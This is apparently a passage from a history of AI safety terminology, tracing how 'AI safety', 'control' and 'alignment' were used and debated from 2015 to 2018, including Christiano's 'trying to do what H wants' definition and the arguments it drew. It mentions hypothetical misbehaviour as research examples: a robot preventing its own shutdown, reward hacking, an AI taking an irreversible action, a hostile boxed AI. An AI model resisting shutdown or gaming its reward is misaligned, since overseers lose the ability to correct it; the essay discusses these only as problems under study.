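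Researchers could learn a good deal about clumsy robots from the vase test, but a robot might pass it out of ignorance. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Jessica Taylor, who led the new project, described a robot whose goal is to have a sandwich in a room. If it walks over and makes one, it succeeds 99.9% of the time. The remaining risk includes a person switching the robot off. If the robot can prevent that, its chance of success might rise to 99.9999%. A robot that doesn't know about off switches will make the sandwich without interfering with anyone, but its good behaviour will end when it learns about them.

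For this reason Taylor and colleagues called a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, or not thinking of some strategy. At least one idea in *Concrete Problems* fails this requirement, namely that designers might deter reward hacking by keeping an agent from understanding how its reward is generated. Bensinger's socially inept nanotechnologist apparently fails it too. In July 2016 MIRI was still fairly close to Yudkowsky's 2001 position on this point.

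Nobody could test MIRI's requirement in 2016, because no system could build the house, let alone plan to lock the family out. Amodei answered in the August interview that science makes most of its progress by trying something, seeing which part of the problem remains, and trying again. But he and his co-authors also wanted methods that would carry over to more powerful systems, and Taylor and colleagues also suggested experiments, including a set of video games with deliberate bugs that a clever player could exploit but shouldn't. I suspect most readers will want both kinds of work, as MIRI said it did.

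### "Short-term", "long-term" and "accidents"

People soon began to identify with one half of the 2015 document or the other. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and noticed how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. In her introduction to Seth Baum's interview with Amodei, published as *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), she remarked that the same researchers then talked about control, transparency and bias, which also matter for advanced AI. Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that October that there was no need to choose and that some actions would address both kinds of threat (Baum, 2016).

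David Krueger, who co-wrote *ARCHES*, later gave two reasons for disliking the labels. They group AI ethics with keeping cars from crashing, although hardly anyone works on both, and they imply that existential risk is far away. The 2015 document supports the first complaint, since its short-term half covers topics ranging from unemployment and privacy to proofs about software. The second complaint also has some merit. Taylor described her agenda as one of several on "long-run AI safety", but it was based on the assumption that AGI might well arrive within a couple of decades. An outsider would have taken "long-term" to mean generations away.

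In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) were still looking for a clearer way to divide up the research. They hoped a better account would reveal neglected areas.

An earlier proposal, from about 2017, was to remove the division by talking about "AI accidents". Tallinn had already said by 2012 that in pessimistic moments he felt more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. The later proposal took its definition from Amodei and colleagues and was meant to replace "AI risk", which many people used to mean only the risk of a catastrophe. A sceptic who worried about self-driving cars but not about superintelligence had to say that he didn't believe in AI risk. If everyone spoke of accidents, he and Bostrom could disagree about how severe an accident to consider, from a car crash or a household robot that cooks the cat for dinner up to the paperclip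 maker. Newcomers would also understand from the word that no malice was involved.

The argument for saying "AI accidents" is sensible as a point about manners, but readers immediately pointed out a drawback. Someone could get people to agree that accidents are worth preventing and then treat that as agreement about superintelligence. Another reader worried that computer scientists might relabel their work as AI safety to get grants, as chemists had done with nanotechnology. He wanted to keep AI safety separate from AGI safety, because work on AI safety might not help much with AGI safety. The word "accidents" also leaves out deliberate misuse, and harms such as mass unemployment that come from AI working as intended. "AI accidents" never replaced either "AI risk" or "AI safety".

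### Was it a bid for legitimacy?

Krueger has since claimed that people worried about extinction tried to make their subject respectable around 2015 by adopting the term "AI safety" and stretching it to include problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. He cites *Concrete Problems* as an example. He thinks this partly worked but diluted the term, and that people later promoted "existential safety" to undo the damage.

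He was close to the events, and Amodei and colleagues thanked him for detailed feedback on their paper. But he was writing years later about other people's motives, and documents from the time only partly support his account.

CSER was already calling Bostrom and Yudkowsky "AI safety researchers" on the day it announced the letter. The name was therefore in use before mainstream researchers widened it, which makes "adopted" the weakest word in the claim. The claim's reference to self-driving cars fits the 2015 priorities document, which discusses them repeatedly, much better than *Concrete Problems*, which barely mentions them. Olah (2016) announced that paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and called its five problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems, which is nearly the reverse of passing off car safety as work on extinction.

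There is better evidence that the authors wanted to make a familiar worry acceptable to their colleagues. They certainly knew of it, since Amodei and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt had met MIRI in 2013 to discuss its strategy, according to Open Philanthropy, a funder that both men advised. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, recommended the paper in a post of the same title. Karnofsky (2016) called four of the authors friends and technical advisors, and said the paper showed the kind of research he would be most excited to fund to reduce risks from advanced AI. Olah complained that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". MIT Technology Review described the paper as Google's attempt at a middle position in the argument over superintelligence.

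Amodei gave his own reasons in the August interview. He had worked on speech recognisers that were nearly as good as people on clean recordings but terrible with accents or background noise, and he expected such failures to matter more once AI controlled physical machinery. He had also found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but he wanted to study systems that people were building or soon would be. He said that the extreme scenarios might come eventually, that he was glad someone was thinking about them, and that his difference with the AI safety community was "more tactical". He was explaining why he preferred experiments, though the remark could be read as a confession that the framing was strategic. It seems fairest to say that the authors presented the subject in a respectable way because they also thought it was the better way to work on it, although nobody would be likely to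 admit to a more calculated motive in a public interview.

The wider name did bring people in. Amodei reported that several researchers had approached him since he moved to OpenAI, wanting to work on these problems, and that the reception had been warmer than he expected. He was not a neutral judge of his own paper, and he was speaking only two months after it appeared. The experiments that followed are easier to check. Researchers at DeepMind built *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple simulated environments much like those proposed in *Concrete Problems*. In one, an agent must get from one place to another without doing anything irreversible. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) also mentions inverse reward design, a method in which the agent treats its stated reward as incomplete. The method avoids side effects to some degree, which is more than anyone had shown for the ideas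 in the 2016 paper.

Etzioni told a reporter that *Concrete Problems* was the work of "the right people asking the right questions." That September he published an article arguing that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. He could now approve of AI safety without believing in the danger that the name had stood for in January 2015. Krueger noticed the same thing much later at the British government's AI institute, where a fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher.

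The old meaning survived alongside the new one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of AGI, and in the next sentence calls *Concrete Problems* a landmark in that field. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a broader programme in which "alignment" was one of four parts, alongside robustness, monitoring and the hazards of deployment. Steinhardt and John Schulman co-wrote both this paper and *Concrete Problems*. Safety engineers later complained that AI researchers used "safety" far more broadly than safety engineering does. By 2024 even Anthony Aguirre, who directed the Future of Life Institute, objected to the broad usage. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, he advised people worried about deepfakes to refer to deepfakes specifically.

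## 2016–2018: How "alignment" was adopted, and for what reasons

At the start of 2016, a researcher who worried that AI might wipe out humanity could call the subject AI safety, the control problem or value alignment and be understood by colleagues. By the end of 2018, a prize, a newsletter and an online forum had "alignment" in their names, and researchers at DeepMind were using the word too. No institution decided on the change, and the closest thing to a decision was a private email discussion among about a dozen people in 2017. Most of what outsiders know about that discussion comes from one participant, Paul Christiano.

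### Yudkowsky's talks

One of the earliest firmly dated uses of the whole phrase is Yudkowsky's *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk he gave at Stanford University on 5 May 2016. In the abstract he asked what goals people should point very advanced machines at. His example of an open problem was whether anyone could get an extremely powerful agent to move one strawberry onto a plate safely, even if they could specify its preferences exactly. He thought the open problems had little to do with Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people.

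In the talk, he said that alignment theory begins when somebody notices that a robot's utility function, the score it tries to maximise, differs from what people want, and looks for a repair that won't "just break again later".

That October, Yudkowsky gave a shorter version of the Stanford talk, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (2016), at a New York University conference on the ethics of artificial intelligence. He spoke in a session on AI and human values. When he published a transcript of the Stanford talk, he called alignment a "relatively new field".

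MIRI's staff kept using the word "alignment" with outside audiences. In a 2017 talk at Google, Soares described his subject as aligning smarter-than-human AI with its operators' goals. His example was the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron in Disney's *Fantasia*. The broom keeps fetching water because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, much as the paperclip maker keeps counting.

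Soares offered the talk to readers as an introduction to "AI risk", and one reader praised it as an introduction to "AI safety". Evidently, readers could follow the argument without noticing that the subject had a new name.

### Christiano's three terms

Christiano was still using the word "control", which he had taken from Bostrom, instead of "alignment". On *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he ran with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, he speculated about how to design safe and efficient AI systems.

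In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, he was already considering how other people would receive such names. He thought "scalable AI control" was probably more widely acceptable than alternatives such as "the superintelligence control problem" or "omni-safety". He argued that researchers should look for techniques that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI becomes more capable, rather than techniques that will eventually break down or need a stream of new inventions to keep up.

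In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"*, published on 19 November 2016, Christiano (2016) treated the competing names as labels for three increasingly specific problems. "AI safety" covered the risks from AI in general, especially powerful AI. "AI control" meant making sure that AI systems try to do the right thing and don't competently pursue the wrong one. "Value alignment" meant working out how to build systems that share human preferences.

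A burglar who uses an obedient AI to plan a break-in creates a safety problem under this scheme, but not a control problem, because the AI is trying to do what its user wants. If an AI knows very little about human values but reliably stops and asks before it does anything drastic, its designers have made progress on control but not much on value alignment.

Christiano had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* five months earlier, so he knew firsthand how much "AI safety" had come to include. He let the term stay broad rather than try to reclaim it for catastrophic risk, and he already had a narrower name, "control", for the problem he cared about most.

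Yudkowsky also treated "value alignment" as one part of something larger. But Christiano shortened that phrase to "alignment" in his title, and MIRI used "alignment" for the larger thing.

### The emails of 2017

Bensinger started the email discussion. According to Christiano's 2018 account, Bensinger suggested using "AI alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem" because people already used the two terms in more or less the same way. Bensinger later explained that he meant the part Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, between developers and their AI. Christiano had always meant this by "control".

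The dozen participants were not a representative sample. Many worked at MIRI, and Christiano described them as people who often used the term already. He had no strong feelings about terminology and went along with them. He changed the name of his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment" and moved "alignment" from the narrowest of his three problems to the middle one.

It didn't take over all of the old meaning, though. The group had discussed a compromise definition that included two ways of coping with an AI that isn't trying to do what people want: improving its incentives and limiting the damage it can do. In 2018 Christiano kept only the part about incentives. He excluded measures such as locking an AI in a very secure box, which he still counted as part of the control problem.

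Christiano's account is a recollection, but he wrote it only about a year after the emails. He later admitted that he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger intended. The web address he moved the blog to did not exist before 2017, which supports his date. The old posts moved with the blog, which can mislead anyone trying to date the change. For example, a bibliography now lists the November 2016 post under *AI Alignment*, although the blog almost certainly didn't have that name yet.

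By the end of 2018 he was a little weary of the subject. He said he had changed the language on his blog several times at other people's request, and that each change had made things more confusing.

### A prize, a newsletter and a forum

Some people outside this group also used the word, usually with "value" attached. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute published a list of principles for AI that many researchers signed. Under one principle, headed "Value Alignment", designers should make sure that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems stay in line with human values. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge had a Value Alignment Project.

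The shorter form spread through smaller ventures. In November 2017, two contributors to LessWrong, a website where many of these researchers post their work, announced an AI Alignment Prize (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017). Christiano provided the $5,000 in prize money, and anyone could enter by publishing work online by the end of the year. No organisation backed the prize. They wanted to encourage research on aligning the goals of a stronger-than-human AI with humanity's.

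The first round drew 40 entries and paid $15,000 to six winners, according to LessWrong's *2017 2019 ai alignment prize*. Interest then fell, and the fourth and last round drew only 10. The same page gives the total paid as $50,000, but the four rounds ($15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000) add up to $60,000. The organisers and their readers later named the prize's low prestige and the amount of the organisers' time it took up as obstacles.

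The announcement referred entrants to a list of possible topics that Christiano had written for people seeking funds. The list, *AI alignment topics*, defined alignment as building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". This is very broad, and he immediately added two restrictions. He wanted to fund work that advanced alignment more than it advanced AI in general, and he was interested only in existential risk from AI that has irreversible, unintended effects on the course of society, not in short-term problems.

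The topics were mostly technical. He asked, for instance, how few human judgements a learning system needs, and whether researchers could explain precisely why some approaches to alignment will never work. But he also asked how to define the "right" behaviour for an AI, which is as much a philosophical question as an engineering one. Slepnev went further when he announced the AI Alignment Prize. He also welcomed strategic research on related social, economic and political issues, so an economist could have entered an essay on arms races.

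By the spring of 2018, Open Philanthropy had defined alignment as the problem of creating AI systems that will "reliably do what their users want them ...", even once the systems are much more capable than those users. Bensinger said he used roughly the same definition. Open Philanthropy was by far the richest organization to use the word, so its definition mattered to anyone who wanted a grant.

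In April 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, sent out the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter, which summarised new research. Around the same time, the Future of Life Institute began a podcast series called "AI Alignment". Its first episode was *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. The institute promised conversations with both technical and non-technical researchers because it considered alignment "fundamentally interdisciplinary".

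The Alignment Forum followed in July, as a place for researchers to publish and discuss their work. In November Jan Leike and his colleagues at DeepMind wrote about "the agent alignment problem", the problem of getting an artificial agent to behave as its user intends. They introduced it as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on real-world problems. They wanted solutions that would carry over to much more capable systems, but a company might want such an agent even if it didn't believe in any catastrophe.

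The newsletter and the forum probably did more to spread the word than any definition did, since they put it in front of the same few hundred people every week. This is a guess, because the surviving accounts contain no figures for how often anyone used it. The general public encountered the term later. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

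### Why "alignment"?

The people involved gave several reasons for preferring the word, and it matters when they gave them.

Bensinger's complaint that "Friendly AI" sounded like a project about kindness explains why MIRI dropped the phrase from its research agenda in 2014, but it explains little about the following years. The phrase had been gone from the agenda for well over a year when Yudkowsky spoke at Stanford, and Christiano was replacing "control", not "Friendly AI". Bensinger also made the complaint in hindsight. On Arbital, Yudkowsky listed "Friendly AI" among the other names for the field without criticizing it.

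There is better evidence that people disliked "control". Yudkowsky had objected in writing by January 2017 that the word sounds adversarial. Christiano said in 2018 that he switched because several people were unhappy with it, and that he sympathised. Both statements date from the time of the change or soon afterwards, and they are consistent.

Yudkowsky seems to have settled on "alignment" before he wrote down his objections to the older terms. LessWrong keeps successive versions of his Arbital article. In the earliest, he called the field "value alignment theory" or "AI alignment theory" and mentioned a few other names without criticising them. He added the objections to "control" and "AI safety" in a later revision, along with the comparison to pointing a rocket. He may have held these opinions from the start, but the added passage is better evidence of how he defended the word than of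 why he chose it.

Not everyone disliked "control" very much, either. Bensinger recalled that Russell disliked "the control problem" in 2014, but Russell subtitled his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control".

A third reason was to have a name for a narrower, technical problem. Bensinger explained this most clearly in a message that Christiano quoted in 2018. Bensinger wanted a term that would keep people's attention on the design and engineering of AI systems, so that they could work through technical questions without feeling pressure to debate bad actors, conflicts between groups, or "garden-variety machine ethics and moral philosophy". "AI safety" and "beneficial AI" were too broad, because people commonly used them to include deliberate misuse.

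This was apparently a private message. Christiano gave no date for it, but Bensinger must have written it by 2018. That spring he made a similar point in public, saying he liked his preferred definition of alignment because it left out disagreements about values and problems of coordination between people, including Bostrom's first principal-agent problem, between a project's sponsors and its developers.

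Christiano also wanted a narrow term, but that can't be why he switched to "alignment" in 2017. He already had a term for his problem, and "alignment" was arguably worse as a narrow term because MIRI was using it for nearly everything.

The remaining reason is the one usually given, that the researchers wanted to distance themselves from reliability research and AI ethics. Bensinger comes closest to saying this in his message, and he plainly wanted to avoid some kinds of ethics. But in 2017 "machine ethics" usually meant trying to give machines moral rules, as Asimov did in fiction, and Yudkowsky had set the same thing aside in his Stanford abstract. Neither mentioned unfair hiring software or biased photo labels. Yudkowsky was also willing to explain alignment to a room full of philosophers and bioethicists, which someone trying to avoid them would be unlikely to do.

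As for reliability research, none of these statements mentions self-driving cars. MIRI's July 2016 agenda treated distributional shift, a standard reliability problem, as the same technical challenge as one of its own problems. The best evidence that researchers wanted to keep away from ordinary accidents is the line in Christiano's list of topics that excludes short-term problems. But he wouldn't have needed that line if the word "alignment" had been enough to exclude them.

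The usual explanation appears in a second-hand account from some years after the change. A participant in an online discussion reported seeing Yudkowsky and Ben Pace, who helped run LessWrong, tell people that "AI alignment" was the preferred term. The participant understood that the purpose was to separate existential risk from the other ethical and security concerns that "AI safety" had come to include, but had only seen people from the LessWrong community say this. In the same discussion, an economist who taught undergraduates at Smith College said he much preferred "AI safety" because newcomers found it far clearer.

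By then, people may well have kept using "alignment" partly to distance their work from other research, but it is much harder to find anyone who gave that as a reason for adopting the word.

### Was it a rebranding?

David Krueger gave a simpler explanation in an online discussion in about 2023. He described "AI alignment" as a rebranding of the community that worked on existential safety, which he said needed a new name once "AI safety" had become diluted.

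Others in the discussion disagreed. One thought that people had used "alignment" for existential safety from the beginning, so the word was not a rebranding, though perhaps a poor name. Christiano pointed out that Bensinger had suggested the word to him as a replacement for "control", which was much narrower than "safety". Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had argued with Christiano about the term in 2018, cited older documents to show that people had used it broadly from early on.

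Even the participants had some trouble with the dates. Christiano at first believed that Yudkowsky's Arbital article came much later than his own switch to "alignment". He withdrew this when he learned that the article was old and that the Internet Archive had not indexed it until late 2017.

The dates contradict Krueger on the origin of the word. MIRI was writing "aligned AI" in November 2014, before the open letter of January 2015 and well before anyone had broadened "AI safety" to cover cleaning robots. Yudkowsky gave his Stanford talk the month before *Concrete Problems* appeared. "Alignment" therefore can't have been invented to repair the damage done by broadening "AI safety".

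Krueger has a better case about how the word spread. Christiano's switch, the prize, the newsletter and the forum all came after June 2016, when "AI safety" had visibly widened. Bensinger complained that "AI safety" covered too much, although his example was misuse rather than car crashes. The Alignment Forum is a fair example of what Krueger describes. One participant in the discussion said that the forum's intended subject had always been technical research on stopping AI from killing everyone. By 2018, people whom the Cambridge centre would have called "AI safety researchers" in 2015 were posting on a forum named after alignment.

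Krueger came to the subject through academic machine learning, where he could easily have heard "AI safety" for a year or two before he heard much about "alignment". By November 2018 he had co-authored DeepMind's paper on agent alignment. For someone in his position, "alignment" was the newer name. At MIRI, however, it had appeared in a research agenda's title before "AI safety" did, and for Christiano it replaced a third name.

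"Rebranding" is a reasonable description of how the community's name changed between 2016 and 2018, provided it doesn't imply a plan. The community adopted a word that some of its members had used since 2014. Only one person left a detailed account of switching. He switched because his colleagues disliked "control", and he would have been content with either word. Krueger said that he hadn't meant to start a historical debate, and that having good terms from then on mattered more.

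## 2018: Two rival definitions of "alignment"

Christiano took up the word "alignment" at his colleagues' request and then defined it in a way that some of them disliked. On 7 April 2018 he wrote in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* that an AI, A, is aligned with its operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do," even if A fails. MIRI's definition on Arbital focused on success, since it described alignment research as work on getting good outcomes from advanced AI.

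People argued about the difference on LessWrong that April, and again in November when Christiano's post appeared there as part of a series of his writings. The exchanges were long and unusually polite, and people spent much of the time working out what the others meant.

### Trying and failing

An AI aligned in Christiano's sense can still do a lot of damage. It might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or fail to realise that H would mind it. It might also build a second AI that isn't aligned while trying to build one that is. Teaching it more about the world or about H would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

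The phrase "trying to do what H wants" is ambiguous when an assistant buys apples for a boss, H, who prefers oranges. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading, the phrase refers to the particular thing H wants, which is buying oranges, so the assistant isn't trying to do it. On the *de dicto* reading, the assistant is trying to do whatever H wants but is wrong about what that is. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so he counted the assistant as aligned.

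The *de re* reading would require an aligned AI to be right about H's preferences, so alignment research would have to include a good deal of psychology and moral philosophy. Christiano thought this definition was reasonable but preferred not to use it, because it would bring in many problems that he thought were much less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques.

The assistant could ask about the fruit. Christiano said that an aligned AI would decide whether to ask by guessing how much the choice matters, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be. It could get this wrong too, failing to ask when it should have, and still be aligned.

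He called his definition "extremely imprecise" and hoped that a sharper concept would emerge as research progressed. He thought "what H wants" was even more troublesome than "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. He meant some idealised version of H's wishes, which he couldn't yet define, rather than whatever H asks for at the moment. Wei Dai missed this for part of their exchange and later said that the misunderstanding accounted for a big part of their apparent disagreement.

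### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, who had just started the Alignment Newsletter, restated the idea in a comment that some readers found more illuminating than the post. He compared two ways of dividing the work of building an AI that does what people want.

Researchers had usually first tried to define the behaviour they wanted and then looked for a way to produce it. Shah called this a split between definition and optimisation. Under this approach the definition matters a great deal, because a powerful system that optimises for a slightly wrong one can do enormous harm. A small example is Russell's imaginary heating system, which seals the office vents because nobody specified that the office needs fresh air.

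Christiano's approach instead splits the work into motivation and competence. Researchers first find out how to build an AI that tries to help, and then make it good at helping. Shah liked this split because the first part seemed to contain most of the urgent problems. An AI that tries to do what people want will still make mistakes, but he thought it was much less likely to cause human extinction. It should realise that it doesn't fully understand what people value, help them work it out, and avoid drastic, irreversible actions in the meantime.

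His main evidence was that people manage something similar. We can easily imagine a person who sincerely wants to help somebody else, even though nobody can write down another person's goals exactly or calculate the best way to achieve them. Shah also pointed out that researchers had spent years modelling AI systems as perfect optimisers and had found many negative results and few positive ones.

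He acknowledged that this approach was informal, while the older one had mathematics behind it. Few people had worked on it, so nobody knew whether it would succeed. He also expected many researchers to argue that any sufficiently intelligent system will act like a perfect optimiser anyway, leaving its designers with the old problems, but he didn't find that argument convincing.

The comparison with people is only partly reassuring, because although well-meaning people seldom destroy much, few of them have the power to. Shah accepted that a well-motivated AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by building an unaligned successor. His claim was about which danger was bigger, and no experiment in 2018 could have settled it.

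### Well-meaning AIs that corrupt their users

Wei Dai agreed that the split could be useful for breaking up a large problem, but he objected to the suggestion that everything urgent was on the motivation side. Under Christiano's definition, helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs became matters of competence instead of "alignment", which made them sound less urgent.

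He thought they might be as dangerous as bad motives. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those in their training, and he saw no reason to expect human values to hold up better. A perfectly obliging AI might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development couldn't keep up. It might invent entertainments far more addictive than video games. If someone asked for its help with a moral question, it might sincerely produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

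Shah expected people to deal with much of this through caution and agreements rather than technical research. If the operators understood that they needed time to think about their values, a well-motivated AI would help them take it. Wei Dai asked why the same reasoning didn't make research on motivation less urgent, since people could also agree to stop developing AI until they had solved that problem. Shah replied that it is easier to agree on rules for something new than to interrupt something already under way. This is a fair distinction, but his argument depends on governments and companies making the rules early, and Wei Dai thought coordination would most likely fail.

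Christiano explained his priorities with rough numbers. He gave a more than one-in-three chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within 20 "subjective" years, and guessed that in those cases alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the future's value. With the chance taken as one in three, the expected loss is nearly 7% of that value, or about 0.3% for each of the 20 years. He thought that work on how human values change was perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

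Wei Dai thought the two dangers were comparable, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within those 20 years. But he said that around 20 people were working full-time on motivation and, as far as he knew, nobody was working on the corruption of values. He argued that even if that risk were ten times smaller, two people should be working on it. Christiano said he would be happy with ten people on motivation for every one on value drift. Although they disagreed widely about the size of the risk, Christiano's ratio also implied that more people should be working on it.

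The remaining disagreement was about the word "alignment" itself. Wei Dai worried that if Christiano called alignment the most urgent problem, readers who knew MIRI's definition would misunderstand him. Wei Dai also felt that by using Christiano's definition he was implicitly accepting Christiano's priorities, even when everybody knew which definition was in use. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle what people work on. He first said he shouldn't have written in his post that the other problems were less urgent, but later decided that the sentence was roughly what he meant, and it is still in the post.

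Wei Dai then suggested keeping "AI alignment" for the broad field and calling the narrow problem "AI motivation", a name he took from Shah. Christiano replied that most people who said "alignment" already meant the narrow problem, so the word should keep that meaning. He also thought "motivation" made software sound too much like a person. He proposed calling the broad field "beneficial AI" instead. Wei Dai thought this was the best arrangement on the merits and was willing to accept it if everyone else switched too.

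Christiano guessed that MIRI would find "beneficial AI" too broad, and Bensinger had already rejected the term for that reason.

### What counts as trying?

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, had a more basic complaint that Christiano's condition was too vague and, so far as it was clear, too weak to deal with the urgent core of the problem.

Her test case was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches how somebody behaves and infers what goals would explain it. Suppose the program assumes that people generally achieve what they set out to do, and it watches a man who misses his bus three mornings a week. It will conclude that he likes missing the bus, and it may start delaying him. You could describe the program as trying to do what he wants but mistaken about what that is, like the assistant with the apples, or as trying to make him miss the bus.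 Kosoy asked where the line was between being wrong about a person's wishes and pursuing something unrelated to them. She argued that the answer seemed to depend on how an observer interprets the program as well as on the program itself.

Shah thought inverse reinforcement learning, as she described it, was not aligned in Christiano's sense, though he could see the case was fuzzy. He was more confident that it was not corrigible, meaning easy for people to correct. This matters to the man with the missing shoes because a program that treats his complaints as evidence about what he wants resembles the assistant. A program that no longer changes its conclusion when he complains is of little use to him, even if it is trying to help.

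Kosoy also described a hypothetical system that seems to meet the definition perfectly but is still useless. The AI's model of the world contains a symbol for "true reward", defined as whatever the user really wants, and the AI always acts to get as much true reward as it expects it can. It is therefore trying to do what the user wants, and anything terrible it does is an innocent mistake. But unless its designers also give it sensible assumptions about what true reward is, it could do anything.

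In her example of a catastrophic mistake, an AI becomes convinced that it is inside a simulation run by a hostile superintelligence, and that in this simulated world the user would approve some irreversible action. It takes the action, but the world is real. Shah saw no argument that this was likely, let alone more likely than an AI having the wrong goal. Kosoy answered that people might need to start work early even on an unlikely risk, if it is severe and takes a long time to solve.

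Shah still preferred to begin with motivation, because an imperfect method can be the better plan if it is ready when people need it. He illustrated this with a bet on whether 21 tosses of a fair coin would produce more heads than tails. One machine is easy to build and reports each toss with a 1% chance of error. Another makes no errors but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. The first machine identifies the winning side about 97% of the time. Someone who waits for the second, and guesses if it isn't ready, will be right 75% of the time.

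The example works only if the imperfect method removes most of the danger, which was the point in dispute. Kosoy instead wanted mathematical proofs that, under stated assumptions, an AI would not fall too far short of what its user could have hoped for. She compared building AI to sending a spaceship to Mars, where trial and error is too expensive and engineers need theory to interpret their tests on Earth. Shah doubted that anyone could write down realistic assumptions about something as messy as the real world.

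Even people who liked Christiano's definition didn't always apply it the same way. Wei Dai asked them to imagine a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person, with access to an extremely intelligent machine that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the machine destroys the world while answering it. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation meant no harm. When Wei Dai asked about the whole system, Shah said it had no single motivation. Christiano said the system was not aligned in situations where the imitation would ask such a question. Shah later adopted roughly this view.

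Under Christiano's answer, a system can go from aligned to unaligned because someone asks it something different. Wei Dai asked when, in that case, anyone could say they had solved the problem. Kosoy could not build a proof on a concept like this. But the name of a research field can be much vaguer than a term in a theorem, and Shah was probably right that most cases would be clear to anyone who knew all the facts.

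### Keeping an eye on the outcome

Bensinger's definition that spring was close to Christiano's in wording but stricter about results. He wanted a way to use AGI for at least some ambitious tasks without inadvertently causing anything terrible, judged by the operators' preferences, stated or unstated. This was less than getting an AI to do everything anyone could wish for, but much more than getting it to do roughly what the operators had in mind.

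Bensinger wouldn't count a well-meaning AI that accidentally caused a disaster as a success. He thought an aligned system should fail gracefully if its developers didn't foresee some problem. If they made a moral mistake by their own standards, it shouldn't automatically lead to a catastrophe. Otherwise, he said, people might ignore how accident-prone a system was just because the developer "was being dumb".

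He gave another reason in 2023. If the name referred only to good motives, researchers might neglect useful approaches, such as limiting what an AI can do, because they didn't count as alignment.

Christiano had argued from the beginning that defining alignment by good outcomes made the term far too broad. In 2018 he asked whether the definition included making an AI better at predicting the world, since better predictions usually lead to better results. If it did, the term no longer distinguished alignment from ordinary progress in AI. A defender could reply that a "sufficiently advanced" AI already predicts well, but someone would then have to decide what other kinds of knowledge to assume it has.

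Christiano made the point more forcefully in the later discussion with Krueger. Nearly everybody who works on AI believes their work will make the results better, so the definition includes AI ethics, if that research helps, and work on capabilities, if greater capability helps. It even extends beyond safety, because getting more benefit out of an AI also improves the outcome. Someone who thinks the fair distribution of wealth matters to the future could reasonably call that alignment too. Christiano concluded that people who define the word this way cannot complain when others stretch it. He had noticed that the complaints usually came from people, including Yudkowsky, who thought "alignment" had come to include too much.

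In 2018, Wei Dai proposed limiting the broad definition to problems that AI makes much worse or that better AI design might help solve. This would exclude most of physics, one of Christiano's examples of where the broad definition might lead, but it would still include much of AI ethics. For example, a hiring model that reproduces unfair decisions makes an old problem worse, and a better design could help.

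The broad definition describes what MIRI hoped to achieve well, but it is a hard way to decide who is in the field, because you first have to know what will turn out well. Christiano's definition has a clearer boundary, though people can disagree about whether the most important problems are inside it.

The two camps were closer in practice than in their definitions. Christiano said in 2018 that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his narrower definition.

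### Five cases

In April 2018 Christiano listed things that might go wrong even with a well-meaning AI, and asked Bensinger which he would call alignment failures. The list came out of Christiano's discussions with Wei Dai, and the first four cases in the table are from it. The fifth is a hostile AI in a secure box. Christiano had excluded that kind of safeguard from alignment.

| Case | Alignment failure if the test is what the AI is trying to do? | Alignment failure if the test is a good outcome? |
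|---|---|---|
| Somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world. The AI gives in, and its operators would, on reflection, call this a mistake. | No. It was trying to serve them and misjudged the threat. | Yes. They lose something they should have kept. |
| The AI agrees to a binding compromise with a rival AI, and the operators eventually see that the terms were poor. | No. It bargained for them, but badly. | Yes. The bad terms are permanent. |
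| There is a strong moral argument for developing faster. The AI misses it, and half of the universe's potential value is lost. | No. It didn't know. | Yes, and an enormous one. |
| Under pressure from competitors, the AI runs simulations without knowing whether they can suffer. They can. | No. It took a risk on its operators' behalf. | Yes. The suffering is real. |
| A hostile AI does useful work inside a box that it can't escape, and harms nobody. | Yes. It isn't trying to do what its operators want. | No, for as long as the box holds. |

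Christiano said that none of the cases on his list was an alignment problem, because people would face hard questions about threats, bargains and consciousness whether or not they built an AI. An AI might well answer some of these questions, just as it might solve an open problem in mathematics, but that wouldn't make them questions about alignment. But if an AI took control of the world away from people and then never managed to resolve such questions, he would probably call that a failure of alignment.

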